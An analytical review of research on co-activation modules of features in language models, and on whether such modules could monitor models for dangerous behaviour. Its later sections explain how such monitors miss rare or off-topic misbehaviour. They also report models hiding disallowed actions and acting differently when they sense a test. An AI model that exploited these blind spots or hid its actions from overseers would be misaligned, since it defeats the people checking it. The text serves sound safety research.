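The verb averages combine very different results. Steering towards the first letter of a word worked 81% of the time, but steering towards a synonym, an antonym or the past tense never worked. Deng and colleagues suggest that a module can easily promote the names of currencies or the words of one language, whereas almost any word is a synonym of something. They think attention heads may handle such relations instead.

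Some failures also cast doubt on the labels. Amplifying the module for "sink" on past-tense questions about "break" and "hide" produced "sought" and "slid", so this module may represent words that begin with s. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Michael A., 2026) reports a similar mismatch for features that fire when a chatbot explains that it is only an AI. Amplifying them could produce a contemplative tone in one model and a collective "we" in another. It also damaged performance on unrelated tasks, while random directions that disturbed the activations equally did not. Random directions are therefore a weak control for steering results, and amplifying unrelated features would be a stricter one.

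#### Whether the group matters

For country facts, the researchers compared each module with the single feature whose ablation changed the output most. Steering succeeded 83% of the time with single features and 96% with modules for concepts, 83% and 93% for relations, and 75% and 90% for both. The other features in a module therefore improved steering, but a single feature was often enough.

The comparison doesn't establish that the improvement comes from choosing features that fire together. A module contains more features, and amplifying twenty influential features might work better than amplifying one even if the twenty never fired together. The main results don't compare modules with random groups of the same size or with same-sized groups of individually influential features.

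Deng and colleagues also checked what else the ablations damaged. Each row of the next table gives the model's accuracy on the three tasks after they ablated modules from one task. Within a task, they left out questions that overlapped with the ablated concept and relation.

| Source of the ablated modules | Accuracy on country facts | Accuracy on translation | Accuracy on verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
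| Country facts | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Word translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Verb transformation | 73% | 64% | 63% |

The country modules look specific, but the verb modules do not, since removing them made the model fail on more than a quarter of its country facts. However, the model scored 100% on every task before the removals, so it could have become less confident even where its scores stayed high.

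#### What one short prompt can establish

The prompt about China is only about 32 tokens long, and "China" appears in it once. Any two features that fire only on that token have a correlation of exactly 1, however strongly each one fires and whatever each one detects. One could respond to countries in Asia and the other to news about trade. If one of them also fired just as strongly on a second token, the correlation would fall to about 0.70 and the link would disappear.

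The cut-off of 0.9 is therefore strict, but it tests very little when features fire only once, because two such features correlate perfectly if they fire on the same token. If the five strongest features in each of two adjacent layers fire only on "China", all 25 pairs between the layers pass. The resulting module could contain everything distinctive that the model represents at that word, including information that plays no part in answering the question.

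The interventions provide a good reply to this objection, because correlation only identifies candidate modules and the intervention results determine which ones to keep. Amplifying features that merely shared a token with a country's name would be unlikely to make the model answer questions about that country in a different prompt. The modules also recurred across prompts. The main China modules from the capital and currency prompts were identical, and for countries and translations the researchers kept only the features that appeared in every version of a module. Recurrence alone would not rule out a shared token, because all of those prompts contained the word itself, but together with the steering results it makes an accident unlikely.

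This reply applies only to the modules that someone has tested, and the researchers chose those by hand. They began with published descriptions of the features, which were often unhelpful. For example, none of the modules from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain. For countries, they then picked the modules whose removal changed the answer in the most suitable way. For translations and verbs, removing any single module didn't have a suitable effect, so they combined several influential ones.

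The success rates therefore show that a researcher can assemble effective groups from co-activation modules, but not how often a module is a functional unit just as the algorithm found it. The combined groups for words and verbs are not modules in the original sense. Deng and colleagues acknowledge the manual work and suggest an automatic rule, which would keep the most influential modules that recur in all the prompts for a concept. Researchers could then fix the procedure on some countries and test it on others. The rule would also be worth trying on more than one kind of dictionary, because a trial with transcoders instead of sparse autoencoders steered translations successfully only about 27% of the time.

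### Well-organised modules in models of cells

Modules can be well organised without containing the causal knowledge that their themes suggest. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* maps 141 co-activation modules in Geneformer and 76 in scGPT, two neural networks that process gene expression. Many have clear biological themes, such as the cell cycle, immune signalling or metabolism. Some single features also had targeted effects. Among 50 features ablated in Geneformer, the median feature disturbed predictions for genes matching its label 2.36 times as much as predictions for other genes.

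The harder test used cells in which a laboratory had suppressed one gene at a time. Of the 100 suppressed genes, 48 code for transcription factors, proteins that control how active other genes are. If Geneformer had learned this regulation, suppressing a transcription factor should have changed the features associated with the genes it controls. Suppression changed at least one feature for 92 of the 100 genes, but the changed features matched the known targets of only 3 of the 48 transcription factors. With new autoencoders trained on a wider range of tissues, they matched for 5, which did not include the original 3.

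The result gives reason not to infer gene regulation from a well-organized map, but it doesn't show that the modules have no function. The test looked at single features rather than modules, and the laboratory intervened on the cells rather than the neural network. A module could help Geneformer predict expression even if the network had learned only which genes rise and fall together. The test could also have missed some regulation, because suppressing a gene changed fewer than three features on average and the catalogue of known targets is incomplete.

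The same paper shows that module membership can be uninformative. Nearly all of the features without a biological label share a module with labelled ones, but this is weak support for guilt by association. Each layer of Geneformer has only 6 to 12 modules, and these contain at least 96% of the layer's features, so almost any feature would have labelled neighbours.

### Active features and influential ones

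Suppose features A and B always have the same strength, and the later layers of the model use only B. The output then correlates equally well with both features, but ablating A does nothing. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a general version of this point in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*. A never changes without B on ordinary text, so two models that respond differently when someone changes A alone could still behave identically on all of that text, and no amount of activity data from it could distinguish them.

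Attribution adds the missing information, which is how sensitive the output is to each feature. If F is the log-probability of the answer, then on a single token

effect of removing feature i ≈ −fᵢ × ∂F/∂fᵢ

where fᵢ is the feature's strength and ∂F/∂fᵢ is its gradient, the rate at which F changes as the feature gets stronger. A feature with a strength of 10 and a gradient of 0.01 has an estimated effect of 0.1 in size. One with a strength of 1 and a gradient of 0.5 has an estimated effect of 0.5, although it is ten times less active. Running the model once forwards and once backwards gives the estimates for every feature.

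Guo and colleagues tested these estimates on four models. When they ablated single features, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91% to 97% of cases. A linear fit to the features' activity was right in only 17% to 35%, partly because it used only the last token of the prompt. Many features fire only on earlier tokens, so the fit predicted no change for them, which counted as a mistake.

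The advantage also held for sets of features. When Guo and colleagues chose up to ten features for each task, sets chosen by attribution had larger average effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation with the output, for every combination of model and task. They scored each feature separately, so the result is evidence about choosing influential features, not about finding features that work together. The estimate holds only for modest changes, and it was badly off for most features when the researchers steered with five times a feature's maximum observed strength.

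Activity and influence can also be combined. Circuit tracing, the method behind attribution graphs, starts from the direct connection between two transcoder features, which measures how far the direction that feature i writes matches the direction that a later feature j reads. This connection, Vᵢⱼ, is the same for every text. In a large dictionary, however, many pairs have a strong connection by accident, although the two features never fire on the same token. One remedy is to weight each connection by co-activation:

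Wᵢⱼ = Vᵢⱼ × mean(fᵢ fⱼ) / mean(fⱼ)

The means are taken over all tokens, so two features that never fire together get a weight of zero, even if their connection is strong. Here the model's weights show that a connection exists, and co-activation shows whether the model uses it. The formula still has weaknesses. A tiny connection can get a high score if the two features co-activate strongly, and when one feature suppresses another, their connection gets a low score because they are seldom active together.

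### Neurons that influence the same predictions

Shilov and colleagues used joint attribution to group MLP neurons, rather than dictionary features, in Llama 3.1 8B. For each of 10 million prompts, they multiplied every neuron's activation by its gradient to estimate its influence on the model's most likely next token, and kept the five most influential neurons in each layer. They built their z-score network from these lists and kept modules of at most 128 neurons.

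Joint attribution differs from joint activation because it depends on what the model is about to predict. A neuron that responds to "China" may be active both in a question about the country's capital and in a sentence about its exports, but influence the next word in only one of them. But joint attribution is still a kind of correlation. Two neurons may often influence the same predictions for separate reasons, for example because one promotes French words and the other plurals.

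The researchers therefore tested every module on another 10 million prompts. A module passed the test for a prompt if it met three conditions for some set of layers. First, removing the module's neurons had to change the next-token probabilities by a KL divergence of at least 0.7. Second, keeping the module while removing the other MLP neurons in those layers, except a few that are always influential, had to keep the divergence at 0.2 or less. Third, removing the module along with those other neurons had to raise the divergence to at least 0.7. Without the third condition, a module could meet the second just because the prediction didn't need those layers.

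The six neurons that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an" are the clearest example. On 8,000 random prompts ending in "an", removing the six gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually had almost no effect. Keeping only these six and four neurons that are always influential, out of 86,016 in the same layers, gave a median divergence of 0.053. The larger module they belong to passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an". Removing the six has little effect in some cases, such as after "to give you an", where the rest of the model can supply "example" from the familiar phrase.

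These six neurons are necessary as a group even though no single one is, a pattern Shilov and colleagues call "redundant voting." The most influential neuron and one partner preserve the prediction almost as well as all six. Removing those two from the full group raises the divergence to 0.65, and removing a third raises it to 2.20.

#### Coverage and the random baseline

At least one module passed the tests on 10.3% of the new prompts. To pass, a module had to account for only one layer's contribution while the rest of the model ran normally, so this doesn't mean that the modules fully explain a tenth of the model's predictions. The share of prompts falls to 8.7% if a single module has to account for at least four layers, and to 3.3% if it has to account for at least twelve.

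The random baseline comes from the smaller experiment, which used one million prompts. The real modules covered 9.9% of prompts, and the shuffled modules covered 2.9%. Shuffling moved neurons between modules within each layer but kept every module's size and layers the same, so most of the coverage depends on which neurons are grouped together.

The same experiment also tested co-activation directly. The researchers kept the rest of the procedure but chose the five most active neurons in each layer instead of the five most influential. Three versions covered between 2.5% and 2.7% of prompts, slightly less than the shuffled modules. Choosing neurons by gradient alone covered 6.3%. Combining activation with the gradient raised coverage to 9.9%, so activation helps, even though by itself it did no better than the baseline.

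This is the strongest evidence against using co-activation to find functional units, but it may not carry over to dictionary features. A neuron can be strongly active for several unrelated reasons, so its activity is less informative about the text than that of a feature that is off on nearly every token. The baseline was also demanding, because the shuffled modules were random groups of neurons that attribution had already selected for their influence.

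Shilov and colleagues list several limits. They measured influence and intervened only at the last token of each prompt, so they would miss a module that reads the numbers in a sum at one token and adds them at another. Failing to find a module doesn't prove that none exists, and the results are sensitive to the text used to build the network. Most of the modules they found operate on single words. A language model's labels, which may be inaccurate, describe 42% of the modules as completing common phrases, about 20% as suppressing or promoting particular tokens, and only 4% as retrieving facts or computing something.

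### A comparison on the same features

No published study appears to have compared co-activation modules, attribution modules and size-matched random groups on the same dictionary features. A researcher could do this with existing methods, using one set of autoencoders and one large corpus to build two networks with the same nodes. One network would link features that are active on the same tokens, and the other would link features that influence the same predictions. The same clustering algorithm would then find modules in both networks, within the same range of sizes.

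Each module would need to be compared with many random groups that have the same number of features as the module in each layer. The random features should also activate about as often and as strongly as the module's members, since removing a frequent or strongly active feature disturbs more of the text. Another useful control is a group of the same size whose members have large individual effects but were not selected for firing together or influencing the same predictions. If this group does as well as the attribution modules, attribution is finding important features rather than features that form a unit.

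The tests should use text from a different source, and someone should write down each module's expected effect before seeing any intervention results. They should cover every module the algorithm returns, or a random sample, because the share that pass is still unknown. If co-activation modules passed about as often as attribution modules, they would be the better shortlist for many purposes, since they take less compute and don't depend on choosing a particular output. If they passed no more often than the random groups, their tidy themes would probably come from the text.

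Most of these tests measure effects on the next token, which would give attribution an advantage because it selects features for that effect. A module for a topic or tone might barely change the next word but alter the whole paragraph. To test such modules fairly, researchers should also have the model write several sentences after each intervention, and ask readers who don't know which module was changed to judge whether the text shifted as predicted.

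## Using modules to monitor a model for dangerous behaviour

A group of features can be a useful warning signal without being a functional unit. It only needs to be active when the model misbehaves and inactive otherwise. But a monitor is meant for conversations that nobody has examined yet, and a group that correlates with misbehaviour in one set of texts may not do so in another.

### What a module monitor would measure

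The simplest module monitor would calculate a score for each module in each response, such as the average strength of its features or the value of its eigengene, and raise an alarm if the score went above its normal range. It could also raise an alarm if a module's usual pattern broke down, for example if two features that nearly always fire together began to fire separately. This monitor would need a record of normal behaviour but no examples of misbehaviour. But an unfamiliar language or file format could also break the pattern and cause a false alarm.

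A person could monitor a few hundred module scores, but not all 425,984 features in the dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B. A module score also depends less on any one feature. If three features each miss 30% of the cases of some behaviour independently, all three miss the same case only 2.7% of the time. The real benefit would be smaller, since features that fire together probably miss some of the same cases.

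Module detection is most attractive because it might find groups that nobody had thought to look for. A classifier trained on known kinds of misbehaviour can't be relied on to do this.

### How NeuroCogMap forms its modules

NeuroCogMap, by Sun and colleagues, is the most ambitious attempt so far to use modules of features in this way. They searched 5,683 papers on language models and compiled a list of 45 abilities, such as causal reasoning and fairness, along with benchmarks that test them. They then ran three models on the benchmark questions and answers and averaged each feature's strength over each sentence of an answer, so the samples are sentences from many different tasks.

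Most features dropped out before the grouping began. For Gemma-2-2B, Sun and colleagues kept a feature only if it was active in more than 3% of the sentences, and then discarded the less selective half of what remained. Their measure of selectivity is

G = 1 − mean(x)² / mean(x²)

where x is the feature's strength in each sentence. A feature that is equally strong in every sentence scores 0. One that has the same strength in 5% of sentences and is off in the rest scores 0.95. After this screening, 25,968 features were left, about 6% of the total.

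A method similar to k-means then placed each feature in the module (a "parcel" in the paper) whose average response across sentences was most like its own, with a small penalty for joining features from distant layers. Sun and colleagues tried between 10 and 300 modules, and 270 scored best. Only 40% of the score measured how well the clusters separated. The rest measured how good and how distinct the modules' written descriptions were, and a language model did most of the judging, so the choice of 270 partly reflects how easily a language model could describe the modules. The 270 modules contain between 19 and 577 features each, with a median of 82.

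To test stability, Sun and colleagues repeated the grouping under 16 combinations of two settings: how much of the variation in the data to keep before clustering, and how many rounds of clustering to run. The average Jaccard similarity between a module's members and those of its closest counterpart in another run was 0.79. Changing the number of rounds made almost no difference, which raises that average. Between runs that kept different amounts of variation, the average was 0.73. The modules were therefore reasonably stable, but Sun and colleagues did not vary the dictionary, the text or the 3% cut-off, any of which could change the modules more.

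They also intervened on the modules. In one test, they amplified a module while the model answered up to 100 factual questions, and checked whether the answers moved closer in meaning to the module's description. They report that the outputs shifted in the predicted directions, but the test was lenient because they tried several amplification strengths on each question, kept the best score, and left out answers that did not change. Even a randomly chosen module would sometimes score well if only the best of several attempts counted.

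In another test, they suppressed modules linked to a particular ability and measured the log-probability of correct answers on the matching benchmarks. In Llama 3.1 8B, suppressing the most strongly linked modules lowered this log-probability by 1.08 on average, compared with 0.17 for unrelated modules. The difference is large, but they had chosen the links partly by how much the same kind of log-probability changed when they steered each module.

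### Detecting four kinds of failure

Sun and colleagues built detectors for hallucination (stating falsehoods), social bias, refusal failure (complying with a harmful request) and sycophancy (giving in to the user's opinion). For each problem, they compared good and bad responses and selected the modules and pairs of modules that differed most. They did the same for the 45 abilities, treating each as a weighted set of modules. Next, they reduced each response to 12 numbers. Four measure the total activity of the selected modules and abilities, four measure how far the correlations among them depart from the normal pattern, and four compare the response with the average good and average bad responses. They used logistic regression, a simple standard classifier, to turn these numbers into a probability of failure.

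The table gives each detector's AUC for ranking bad responses above good ones, where guessing scores 0.5.

| Failure | Model and test | Modules | Best other method | Probe on raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Llama 3.1 8B, plain factual questions | 0.691 | 0.673 | 0.632 |
| Hallucination | Llama 3.1 8B, common misconceptions | 0.663 | 0.632 | 0.632 |
| Social bias | Gemma-2-2B, average of four subjects | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
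| Social bias | Gemma-2-9B-IT, average of four subjects | 0.992 | 0.991 | 0.991 |
| Refusal failure | Llama 3.1 8B, AdvBench | 0.984 | 0.852 | not tested |
| Refusal failure | Llama 3.1 8B, JBB-Behaviors | 0.953 | 0.842 | not tested |
| Sycophancy | Gemma-2-2B, factual answers | 0.685 | 0.651 | not tested |
| Sycophancy | Llama 3.1 8B, factual answers | 0.642 | 0.675 | not tested |

The hallucination detector did better on the larger Gemma model. Its average AUC over six benchmarks was 0.840 for Gemma-2-9B-IT, compared with 0.681 for Gemma-2-2B.

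The near-perfect scores for refusal failure and bias are less impressive than they look, because the detector works on finished answers. A refusal is usually obvious from its first few words, so a program that only read the text could probably separate refusals from compliance just as well. Sun and colleagues did not compare the detector with such a program. In the bias test, many questions don't give enough information to settle the answer. The fair response is often to say so, while the biased response names a person or group, so the detector may simply have learned to recognise "cannot be determined".

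Three people labelled 120 of the bias responses, and their majority verdict on whether a response was acceptable matched the automatic label only 64% of the time. Most of the disagreements were over responses that went against a stereotype. A detector that reproduced the automatic labels perfectly would therefore still often disagree with these readers about which responses were biased. Agreement was much higher for refusal failure, at 94%.

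The measured connections between modules may partly reflect answer length. Sun and colleagues correlated the modules' activity across the tokens of each answer, then converted the correlations to a scale where 0.9 becomes 1.5 and 0.999 becomes 3.8. On this scale, some average connections differed by as much as 8.7 between fair and biased responses, so at least one of the two averages must correspond to a correlation above 0.999 or below −0.999. Very short answers would explain such extreme values, because over two tokens, any two modules whose activity changes correlate at exactly 1 or −1.

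#### Unseen kinds of failure

None of these results shows that a detector works on a kind of failure it wasn't trained on. Sun and colleagues trained and tested a separate detector for each data set and each model. They split the responses into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, so each detector was tested on new responses to the same kind of question.

Sun and colleagues' findings suggest that a detector trained on one benchmark would be difficult to transfer to another. In Gemma-2-2B, a module labelled as identifying countries was more active in false answers than in true ones on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. On NQ-Open, which consists of plain factual questions, the same module was more active in true answers, by almost the same amount. Treating the module's activity as a warning sign, as a detector trained on TruthfulQA might, would therefore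 lead to the wrong inference on NQ-Open. Sun and colleagues conclude that there are two kinds of hallucination: the model either fails to check a tempting falsehood or fails to coordinate its retrieval of facts. Even if they are right, whoever runs the monitor won't know in advance which kind to expect.

#### Correcting the failures

Sun and colleagues also tried to prevent failures by amplifying up to three modules that were more active in good responses and suppressing up to three that were more active in bad ones. They chose the steering strength on one set of questions and tested it on another.

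The largest gain was in refusals. Gemma-2-2B refused 98.6% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, up from 38.3%, and Llama 3.1 8B refused 79.8%, up from 72.4%. Gemma-2-2B's average share of fair answers rose from 58.3% to 84.5%, but the larger Gemma model improved slightly on two of the four subjects and got worse on the other two. Llama's accuracy on three sets of factual questions rose by 3 to 6 percentage points. Sycophancy fell by only 1 to 3 points in every model.

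These results are better evidence than the detection scores that the modules are involved in the behaviour. However, the baseline was the unsteered model, not a model steered using random modules of the same size. AdvBench also contains only harmful requests, so a model that refused every request would score 100%.

### How a module monitor could go wrong

The known weaknesses of co-activation modules would each lead to a particular kind of mistake in a monitor.

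#### Talking about crime and committing it

One of the 270 modules responds to text about theft, robbery and cybercrime. In the refusal test, it was more active when the model complied, as we would expect if complying means describing a crime in detail. In ordinary use, it would also be active when the model summarised a trial or helped with a detective novel.

A module for deception could have the same problem, since features that fire together often share a topic. It would then flag conversations about lying, such as one about a philosophy student's essay on Kant's view of lying. It could also miss a model deceiving someone about the state of their code, because the model can do that without mentioning deception.

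#### Behaviour too rare to leave a link

Suppose a model does something dangerous on one prompt in five million, and two features fire together only when it does. In a sample of 10 million prompts, we would expect them to fire together twice. Shilov and colleagues required at least five joint appearances before linking two neurons, and under that rule the pair would have only about a 5% chance of being linked. Raising that chance to 90% would take about 40 million prompts. Lowering the minimum would make the pair easier to link, but it would also link many features that fired together by coincidence.

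A researcher could instead add examples in which someone deliberately provoked the behaviour. That would produce the link, but the resulting module might reflect the method of provoking the behaviour, such as the wording of the prompts.

#### Filters that remove the relevant feature

Filtering out features to keep a network manageable can remove the ones a monitor needs. Deng and colleagues dropped features active on more than 1% of tokens, which would exclude the frequent features that track how confident the model is in its next token. Those features could help catch a model that states guesses as facts. Sun and colleagues dropped features active in fewer than 3% of sentences from benchmark answers, which would probably exclude a feature specific to some dangerous behaviour. Both filters are reasonable for a general map of a model, but a monitor built from that map would miss the features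 they removed.

#### One feature that drowns out the rest

Suppose a module's score is the total strength of its ten features over a 500-token response, and each feature has a strength of 10 whenever it fires. One feature fires at random on half of all tokens, and the other nine almost never fire. The common feature alone makes the total vary by about 110 between responses. If three of the rare features fire on five tokens each, they add 150 to the total, which is only slightly more than the usual variation, even though that combination might never occur in normal text.

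Dividing each feature's strength by its normal variation would let the rare features affect the score, but the score would also jump whenever one of them fired by accident.

#### Modules that training changes

Developers often train a model further after someone has mapped its modules. This can change which features fire together or what a feature's direction represents. Even without further training, the links between features can differ between web pages and biology texts, as in *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*.

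A developer could use biologists' preservation statistics to check whether a module's features still fire together after an update, provided the old dictionary still describes the new model reasonably well. These statistics wouldn't show whether the module still accompanies the dangerous behaviour, so the developer would also need fresh examples of that behaviour from the updated model.

### Ten cases in a million conversations

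Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if the behaviour is rare. Suppose that 10 of a million conversations contain the behaviour, and that the monitor detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 9 dangerous conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be real. For about half of the alarms to be real, the monitor would have to flag only about one harmless conversation in 100,000.

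We can't tell from an AUC alone whether a detector can manage this, because an AUC averages over all possible thresholds. If the scores of good and bad responses follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.99 catches about 83% of bad responses when it flags 1% of harmless ones. With an AUC of 0.84, the average for hallucination in the larger Gemma model, it catches about 18%, and with an AUC of 0.68, about 5%.

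How much false alarms matter depends on what the system does after each alarm. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards against misuse of Fable 5 trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests. That could mean tens of thousands of alarms in a million sessions, but each one only passes the query to a less capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the company reduced the false positives but still chose a wide safety margin that blocks some harmless uses. Fable 5's alarm rate would be impractical if a person had to investigate every alarm for signs that the model was deceiving its users.

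A monitor that takes little compute can still be useful as the first of two stages. If a more careful check of the 10,000 alarms kept 90% of the real cases and 1% of the false ones, about 8 real cases and 100 false alarms would remain. This works only if the two stages make different mistakes. If the second check also flagged text that discusses deception without deceiving anyone, most of the false alarms would remain.

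### Probes and single features

A linear probe is the obvious alternative to a module monitor. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation vector and raises an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold. It needs labelled examples of good and bad behaviour for training, but it doesn't need a dictionary or modules.

Like a probe's output, a module score is close to a weighted sum of the activation, except that each feature's strength can't fall below zero. A probe can use any weights, whereas the modules limit which sums are possible. A probe should therefore usually do at least as well if it has plenty of labelled examples that resemble the conversations it will monitor. A module might do better if there are few examples, or if its limits stop the classifier from relying on accidental patterns in the training text.

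The evidence from NeuroCogMap is mixed. Sun and colleagues found practically no difference between modules and a probe for bias, but for hallucination in Llama 3.1 8B, the modules' AUC was 0.03 to 0.06 higher. They did not report results for such a probe on refusal failure or sycophancy, so the modules' large advantage on refusal failure is over weaker methods, such as measuring how improbable the text is. They also used labelled examples to select the detector's modules, so it lacks the main advantage that modules might have over probes, which is finding problems that nobody has labelled.

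Tests of individual features are not encouraging either. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared classifiers built on selected SAE features with ordinary classifiers built on raw activations, in conditions where features might be expected to help: few examples, very unequal numbers of positive and negative cases, wrong labels, and test text that differed from the training text. The feature-based classifiers did better on some data sets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods did not consistently improve the results.

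Those classifiers did not use modules, so grouping features could still improve detection. Testing this would require comparing a module with its own best feature and with the same number of features chosen one at a time. Sun and colleagues compared their modules with random clusters when they tested the descriptions, but they made neither comparison for detection.

### What laboratories use now

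AI companies have become more interested in monitoring a model's internal activity, but they do not appear to use co-activation modules to do so. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full account of how models work, but now concentrates on safety work that should produce useful results within about 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so their output may reveal less. Another is that Anthropic has to investigate real incidents, including attempts by models to cover up disallowed actions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had already made.

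According to Lindsey, methods that translate activations into text are more promising than a complete breakdown into parts, and Anthropic now uses monitors based on them in production. The team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

One such method is the natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two copies of the language model. One learns to describe an activation in words, and the other to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. People hope to make this kind of discovery with modules, and it doesn't require anyone to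 specify the problem beforehand. But training rewards only accurate reconstruction, not truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

Another method, the Jacobian lens, uses the average effect of a layer's activations on later computation to read out the concepts represented there. The October 2026 issue of *Circuits Updates* describes an improved version that clusters activations rather than features, mainly to discard the clusters that give poor readings. Research on sparse autoencoders also continues, and the June 2026 issue includes early work on a version that uses averages over a whole conversation turn. Such averages might suit a monitor that has to give each response a single score.

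Modules would share a problem with other monitoring of this kind, which can show that an internal state affected a model's behaviour without showing how much or in which direction. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema discusses Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each test transcript, and a judge scored whether the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. The score was high for 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without this, it is hard to know how worried to be about the 43%.

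### What a module monitor would have to show

Before relying on a module monitor, a developer should settle its modules, scores and alarm thresholds, and then test it on a kind of failure that wasn't used to choose them. For example, a monitor built from false answers about geography and history could be tested on a model that misreports the results of its own work. A monitor that catches no new kinds of failure has no advantage over a classifier for known ones, though it doesn't have to catch every new kind.

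The harmless conversations in the test need to be chosen as carefully as the harmful ones. They should include crime fiction, honest discussions of deception, and ordinary refusals and mistakes, so that topic alone can't separate the two groups. The test also needs many of them to show that false alarms are rare. If a monitor raises no false alarms in 300,000 representative conversations, we can be about 95% confident that its true false-alarm rate is below one in 100,000. A few hundred conversations can't establish a rate nearly that low.

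The developer should compare the module monitor with a linear probe, the module's best single feature, random modules of the same size, and a classifier that reads only the text, all on the same conversations. A module monitor that only matches the text classifier would add little, since the main reason to look inside the model is to catch what the text doesn't reveal. Matching the probe could be enough to justify using modules if they needed far fewer labelled examples than the probe.

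Ablation and steering would help the developer decide how far to trust the monitor outside the test. If changing a module changes the dangerous behaviour in many contexts, the developer has more reason to expect the module and the behaviour to stay connected in new conversations. The developer would still have to repeat the detection test after each round of training, using the updated model's own responses.
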